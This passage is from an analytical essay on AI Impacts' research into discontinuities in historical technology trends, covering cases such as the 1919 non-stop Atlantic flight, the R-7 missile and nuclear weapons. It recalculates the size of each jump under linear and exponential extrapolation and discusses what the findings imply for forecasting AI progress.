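The US Navy's flying boat NC-4 shows the effect of range more directly. It crossed in several stages in 1919, a few weeks before Alcock and Brown. According to Grace, its longest hop covered more than half the ocean in about 15 hours, which is at least twice the speed of the fastest liner. But the whole crossing took more than ten days, so it set no record. To set one, an aircraft needed enough range to avoid long delays on the way, though not necessarily enough to cross in one hop.

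Limited range probably delayed supersonic crossings as well. The Fairey Delta 2 set a record equivalent to 984 knots 17 years before Concorde averaged slightly more than that across the Atlantic. The delay may also reflect the cost of developing a supersonic airliner, which a short record flight does not require.

AI Impacts treats the 1919 jump as support for a different idea, that discontinuities are associated with fundamentally new technology. Flight was a fundamental change from ships, but it had been available since 1903 without affecting the transatlantic record. Aircraft could improve much faster than ships because flight was new, but their improvement appeared in the record all at once because they first needed enough range to cross the ocean.

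### The R-7 missile

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* tracks how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic. Until 1957, the top speed was the same for weapons as for passengers, because somebody had to pilot the vehicle. In August 1957, the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. The researchers are unsure of its speed, but think it averaged at least 5,000 knots and more likely about 10,000. At the higher speed, a weapon could travel from Moscow to New York in about 24 minutes, down from around 14 hours.

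AI Impacts compares the R-7 with the rise in aircraft speeds from 138.4 knots in 1937 to 287.5 in 1945. With linear extrapolation:

r = (287.5 − 138.4) ÷ 8.24 ≈ 18.1 knots a year

J = (10,000 − 287.5) ÷ r − 11.9 ≈ 524 years

With exponential extrapolation:

g = ln(287.5 ÷ 138.4) ÷ 8.24 ≈ 0.0888

J = ln(10,000 ÷ 287.5) ÷ g − 11.9 ≈ 28 years

AI Impacts says the jump was equal to at least 100 years of progress, because a missile would have had to travel at less than 2,314 knots to fall below that. This is true only for the linear trend. On the exponential trend, even 10,000 knots is a moderate jump. Eight years, most of them wartime, is also a very short period for estimating exponential growth of 9 percent a year. Aircraft reached 486 knots over the Atlantic in 1958, so their speed had grown by an average of about 6 percent a year since 1937. At that rate they would have needed another 51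 years to reach 10,000 knots. The R-7 was clearly far ahead of aircraft, but whether it was a large discontinuity depends on which trend is used.

Range matters here too, and for missiles it also determines the speed. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early in the flight and then coasts like a thrown stone, so it can only go farther if it starts faster. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the most efficient launch angle is 45 degrees, and then:

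R = v² ÷ a

h = v ÷ √2 = √(a × R ÷ 2)

Here R is the range, v is the launch speed, a is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) and h is the horizontal speed. For the 1,640 nautical miles (about 3,040 kilometres) that Alcock and Brown flew, h is about 3,860 metres per second, or 7,500 knots, which is similar to Grace's figure of about 7,000 knots. At a horizontal speed of 2,314 knots, a missile would fall into the sea after less than 300 kilometres.

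A slow aeroplane can cross the Atlantic if it carries enough fuel, so the size of the jump in 1919 depended on how fast aircraft happened to be when their range became sufficient. But the first ballistic missile to cross on an efficient path had to be about 26 times as fast as the Constellation. Grace points out that a discontinuity was still not inevitable, because if rockets had improved more slowly, or aircraft much faster, aircraft might already have been flying at missile speeds when the first rocket could cross.

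### Whether anyone could have forecast the jumps

Grace argues that someone watching the trends could plausibly have predicted the jump in speed from missiles. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and once rockets were fast enough to reach other continents, the speed of delivering weapons would increase suddenly.

The size of the leap was predictable. AI Impacts' altitude records show that a German V-2 rocket reached 174.6 kilometres in 1944. By the same simplified physics, a rocket that can rise that high can travel twice that distance along the ground, or about 350 kilometres. Crossing the Atlantic required nearly nine times that range, and so about three times the speed. A forecaster in 1944 could have worked out that the first missile to cross would travel at roughly 7,000 knots.

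The date was much harder to predict. The V-2's altitude record had doubled from 85 kilometres in 1942. At that rate of growth, a rocket would have been able to cross the Atlantic by about 1950, seven years before one actually could. Two records are a poor basis for a forecast, but a forecaster would have had this kind of evidence.

The *Daily Mail* prize shows that some people took the possibility of flying the Atlantic seriously six years before the 1919 flight. They also knew how fast aeroplanes flew, so they had a good idea of how much a non-stop crossing would change the record. Grace gives no example of anyone making such a forecast for missiles, and she describes the method knowing the outcome. A forecaster at the time would also have had to decide which of the technologies then improving would eventually cross the ocean. The Atlantic record would not have helped, since it did not change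 between 1909 and 1919.

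## Comparing the cases: smooth trends and explanations for jumps

Of the 38 trends AI Impacts examined, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 had at least one large robust discontinuity. Ten events caused the large robust discontinuities. Those not already described are the Atlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the Paris Gun of 1918, and the George Washington Bridge of 1931. The Paris Gun was a German cannon that fired shells to a height of about 42 kilometres; the previous record was about 17. The bridge's main span of 3,501 feet was nearly twice as long as any before it.

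How rare these jumps seem depends on whether they are measured against years, data points or total progress. AI Impacts found an average of one large robust jump per thousand years of a trend, and only 1.4 percent of new data points produced one. But those points accounted for 14 percent of the total progress in an average trend.

The cases are not independent. Four of the ten events come from three overlapping records of speed across the Atlantic, for messages, passengers and weapons. The Pyramid of Djoser appears in three records of structure height, and the Great Eastern in two of ship size. The smooth trends overlap too, so the overlap does not inflate the overall frequency of jumps. Nine of the 21 case studies contain a large robust jump, or seven of 19 if the three Atlantic studies count as one. Both shares are slightly higher than the 32 percent of trends that contain one. The overlap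 matters more for explaining the jumps, because the four Atlantic events count as only one test of a proposed cause.

The table below applies both kinds of extrapolation to the researchers' working figures for all ten events.

| Event | Metric | Linear jump | Exponential jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Structure height | 36,000 years | 8,500 years |
| Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship tonnage | 1,800 years | 416 years |
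| First Atlantic cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 years | about 200 years |
| Second Atlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 years | 12 years |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 years | 60 years |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Crossing speed | 351 years | 101 years |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | 132 years | 54 years |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | 3.8 million years | 6,800 years |
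| R-7 missile, 1957 | Crossing speed of a weapon | 524 years | 28 years |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Critical temperature | 140 years | 33 years |

If all ten are extrapolated exponentially, five fall below 100 years, though all of them stay above ten years. A straight line may still be better for some of them, as it seems to be for superconductors. The second cable's place on the list is also doubtful because its earlier trend includes the first cable's jump, so neither extrapolation means much. Grace left out the Meidum Pyramid because the trend was unclear after Djoser, and the second cable could be left out for the same reason.

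### Trends that stayed smooth

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2019) reports no jump of ten years' progress, although jumps seem likely when each record machine is a large separate project. It tracks the energy of the particles, the energy available in their collisions, and the Lorentz factor, which measures how strongly relativity affects a moving particle. All three grew roughly exponentially, but they amount to one piece of evidence because the researchers calculated them from a single chart in a university physics course.

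In telecommunications, the usual measure is the data a link carries per second multiplied by the distance it covers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) tracks this from 1840 to 2015. Optical fibre would be a 27-year jump on an ordinary exponential trend. But growth had been speeding up, and the logarithm of the data itself rose exponentially. Against that steeper curve, no advance was ten years ahead. The researchers were less consistent about ships. The Great Eastern's jump was much smaller against a hyperbola, but the ship stayed on Grace's list.

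Transmission speed multiplied by distance gives more direct evidence that fibre arrived smoothly. The best coaxial cable of 1975 carried 274 megabits per second over about a kilometre before the signal needed boosting, while the first commercial fibre system carried 45 megabits per second over up to 10 kilometres. By this measure, fibre was about 1.6 times better, a gain equal to roughly five years of progress at the prevailing rate of 11 percent a year. Fibre's own progress from 1975 to 2000 contained no jump equal to ten years of progress, nor did the capacity of transatlantic cables from 1956 to 2018. In 2023 AI Impacts warned that the study contained uncorrected errors, which it thought unlikely to change the conclusion.

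Two of the smooth trends concern AI. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses the Swedish Chess Computer Association's Elo ratings, which are calculated from game results, for programs on standard hardware. The best rating rose in a fairly straight line from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, equalled four years of progress at the previous rate. It came when the association introduced faster computers just as a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Ratings on two other lists also rose sharply without a change in hardware, so the faster computers explain only part of the gain. The series provides little information about specialised machines such as Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997.

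The other is the record of ImageNet, an annual contest in labelling images. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet mislabelled 16.4 percent of them, while every earlier entry had mislabelled at least 25 percent. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts this result three years ahead of the trend in the error rate, four years ahead of the trend in its logarithm and six years ahead of the trend in its reciprocal. This is weak evidence of smoothness, because the contest had run only twice before and the earlier trend is based on the change between those two years.

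More surprisingly, AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) found that although American deaths from syphilis fell quickly in the 1940s, the largest departure from the trend was only five years. That departure came around 1940, two years before the United States had enough home-produced penicillin to treat ten people. Penicillin was also not clearly better at curing patients who completed their treatment. The earlier combination of arsenic and bismuth reportedly cured over 90 percent of them, but it took about a year, could be seriously toxic, and perhaps only a quarter of patients finished it. Penicillin cut the time to about eight days. This made treatment far less burdensome, but AI Impacts found no data tracking that burden over time.

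Whitney's cotton gin is an ambiguous case. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* estimates that it was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in pounds cleaned per worker per day. An improved version from 1795 cleaned 333 pounds, compared with 125 for the best earlier machine with a credible figure, a jump of 23 years. The original came two years earlier but was somewhat worse. If it supplied only half of the gain, its jump was about 13 years. A large jump in overall value seems unlikely, because some planters still used an older type of gin sixty years later and American cotton production was growing about as fast before 1793 as after it.

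For land-speed records, AI Impacts (2019) found no jump equal to at least ten years of progress when it fitted one straight line to the whole history, but four jumps of 12 to 25 years when it fitted several shorter lines. The change of pace is clearer, with annual progress rising from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour just after the first jet-propelled record.

An invention's fame was a poor guide to whether it produced a jump. Penicillin and Whitney's cotton gin are famous breakthroughs, but neither produced a robust jump in the metrics the researchers could measure, whereas the much less famous Paris Gun did. Grace's impression was that fame and jumps were loosely connected at best, with nuclear weapons as the obvious case of both.

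### New physics, thresholds and effort

New physical phenomena help to explain nuclear weapons and the cuprates, but the other eight events did not depend on any. New physics can also arrive without a sudden gain in usefulness. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, argues that the first version of a new technology is almost always terrible. In the discussion below the article, he says that the laser's physical advantage over other light sources was at least as large as that of nuclear over chemical explosives, yet the first laser was not very useful. Its builders could afford to try a poor version first, whereas Little Boy, the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima, used about a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium.

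Commenters on Grace's earlier post left open whether a weak nuclear weapon would have been easier to build. Korzekwa thought a crude test device, too large and heavy to use as a weapon, probably would have been. A commenter objected that obtaining the nuclear material was the hardest part, so building a weaker bomb would have saved little effort. Korzekwa agreed that the material was probably scarce enough to rule out the usual series of trial versions. If so, this scarcity contributed to the jump along with the physics.

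Thresholds are a better explanation. Range explains the jumps of 1919 and 1957, and similarly, telegraphs worked on land before 1858 but could not affect the Atlantic record until a cable crossed the ocean. But passing a threshold produces a jump only if the technology is already well ahead on the measured quantity. Optical fibre was impractical until engineers reduced its signal loss, and it then entered service at about the level of the best coaxial cable.

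The Atlantic cases also affect an argument about AI that AI Impacts had earlier rejected. The argument is that a machine can replace a person at a task only once it reaches some minimum level in every necessary skill, and by then it may be far better than people at some of them. For example, a self-driving car that is safe enough for all conditions might be much better than a human at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump once such cars became common.

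AI Impacts replied that one process often replaces another but large jumps are rare, and that people can usually combine a machine's strengths with their own, as drivers do with computer navigation. It said it would reconsider if it had missed a pattern of such jumps elsewhere. The Atlantic crossings look like that pattern, which weakens the first reply. The second still has some force, because nobody could give a ship the speed of an aeroplane.

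A lack of earlier effort to improve the metric could explain several of the jumps. Grace suggests that the Germans built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians, accepting a small payload and poor accuracy, so its record altitude was a by-product. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* attributes the Great Eastern to some combination of technological innovation and poor financial decisions. Physicists and programmers worked directly on accelerator energy and chess strength, which both improved smoothly. But transatlantic speed and explosive power jumped even though shipping companies had competed for the Atlantic record before 1919 and armies had always had reason to want stronger explosives. The researchers had only rough guesses of the effort behind each metric, and Grace left this explanation as a question for further work.

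### Features and overall value

AI Impacts also sorted metrics by how closely they follow what people want. A feature is a desirable property, such as a ship's size. A performance measure comes close to the purpose of the activity, such as cotton cleaned per day, and a value measure also accounts for cost. AI Impacts reports that the 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends.

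Double counting exaggerates the difference between product-feature trends and the others. The Empire State Building appears in four series and Columbus's second voyage in three. If each event is counted once, the difference is still large: the 16 product-feature trends have 48 events, or 3 per trend, and the others still have 0.7 per trend. Large robust jumps occurred in 10 of the 16 product-feature trends, in 2 of the 8 technical-feature trends (explosives and superconductors), and in none of the remaining 14.

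AI Impacts had already proposed a reason for such a difference. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres per second, manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but value for money would not, because the better gun would also cost far more. The cost estimates for early nuclear weapons fit this argument.

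The first Atlantic cable also shows that a technology can gain a new feature well before that feature becomes useful. The cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message and failed after about a month. Grace estimates that a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward finding jumps in features, because many of their series cover centuries or millennia, which gives jumps more opportunities to appear, while the AlexNet series covers three years. Overall value is also harder to measure, so few long records of it exist. The evidence supports expecting fewer jumps in broad measures of value, but 14 trends are too few to show that large jumps don't happen in such measures.

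The size of a jump can depend heavily on which measure is used, even for a single event. Nuño Sempere studied ship size and round-the-world travel times independently of AI Impacts. His *Discontinuous Progress* puts the Great Eastern, at 211 metres, about 40 years ahead of the trend in length, which is a tenth of AI Impacts' figure for tonnage.

The switch from length to tonnage cannot explain this if growth is exponential. For ships of the same proportions, volume grows as the cube of length. On a logarithmic scale, this makes both the jump and the earlier growth rate three times as large, so the jump still equals the same number of years of earlier growth. The choice of comparison ships is a more likely cause, since AI Impacts used warships and Sempere used passenger and sailing ships.

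### Jumps and changes of pace

Fifteen of the 38 trends had a relatively sharp change in their rate of growth, and in 14 of these at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace concluded that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely, though she called this a quick observation that needed checking.

The overlap is striking, given that only 20 trends had any jump. But some of it follows from the method, which tends to count the first records after a change of pace as jumps. Grace's conclusion also needs a different statistic, the share of jumps that were followed by fast progress. The 14 out of 15 is the share of trends with a change of pace that had a jump at the same time.

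Progress sped up after some jumps and stalled after others. The doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the invention of the printing press, and airspeed records rose much faster after the Fairey Delta 2. After the Pyramid of Djoser, the Egyptians built four successively taller pyramids in about a century, but then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Apparently nobody built a larger ship than the Great Eastern for forty years. Korzekwa also thinks that major advances often speed up progress, but he cites computer hardware as a counterexample, since its growth stayed remarkably smooth as the underlying technology changed.

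### What the findings have meant for AI

In its earlier page on artificial general intelligence, AI Impacts described jumps of more than about ten years of progress as rare on metrics that people naturally care about. It had verified around five such jumps and found no convincing reason to put the chance of one in AI above an "extremely low base rate". After the larger study, Grace wrote in 2020 that jumps were "more common than I thought previously", though still not that common. She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as evidence that jumps were rare, but the researchers later found many where they had not been looking. This raises the starting estimate for AI but does not strengthen any of the arguments that AI is a special case.

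The change was easy to miss. One reader remembered Grace's article as showing that jumps barely happen, and was surprised by how many it contained when they returned to it two years later.

Readers also disagree about whether past trends are the right evidence. In a published 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a co-founder of AI Impacts, argued about how quickly AI would transform the world. Christiano expected fairly continuous progress, because somebody will usually build a slightly worse system first. Yudkowsky doubted that trends that look smooth in hindsight would have helped forecasters much at the time.

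A commenter on Korzekwa's article used nuclear weapons to make a similar case against relying on trends. Measurements of the masses of uranium and its fission products would have shown how much energy fission could release, but the history of chemical explosives would not have. The commenter also argued that progress in almost any technology looks smooth if one can choose the metric and the period. Korzekwa replied that he was describing what usually happens, and that the bomb was an exception for visible reasons.

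The commenter is right about the size of the bomb's advantage, and physics also set the R-7's minimum speed. But physical reasoning was a poor guide to superconductors, where many physicists expected little further increase in transition temperature just before the cuprates were discovered. The complaint about choosing metrics is weaker against AI Impacts' case studies, which applied a common method and reported 88 jumps.

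Suppose a new AI model is six months ahead of the trend on some test. On this historical scale, that is far below the ten-year minimum for a moderate discontinuity. But counting in years makes jumps in a fast-moving field look small. If performance doubles every year, a ten-year jump multiplies it by about a thousand in one step, so a jump worth less than a year can still matter in practice.

Suppose mathematicians had been resolving one leading open problem a year, and AI systems then resolved 30 in six months. At the earlier rate, this would represent about 30 years of progress, which would be a moderate discontinuity if a single development had produced it. But each result would account for only one of those years, so a sharp change of pace would be a better description.

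Counting only once every six months would make the same wave look like a single jump. AI Impacts' book production series has this problem, since its records are 50 or 100 years apart. It contains four apparent jumps of more than a century, and Grace counted none of them as robust.
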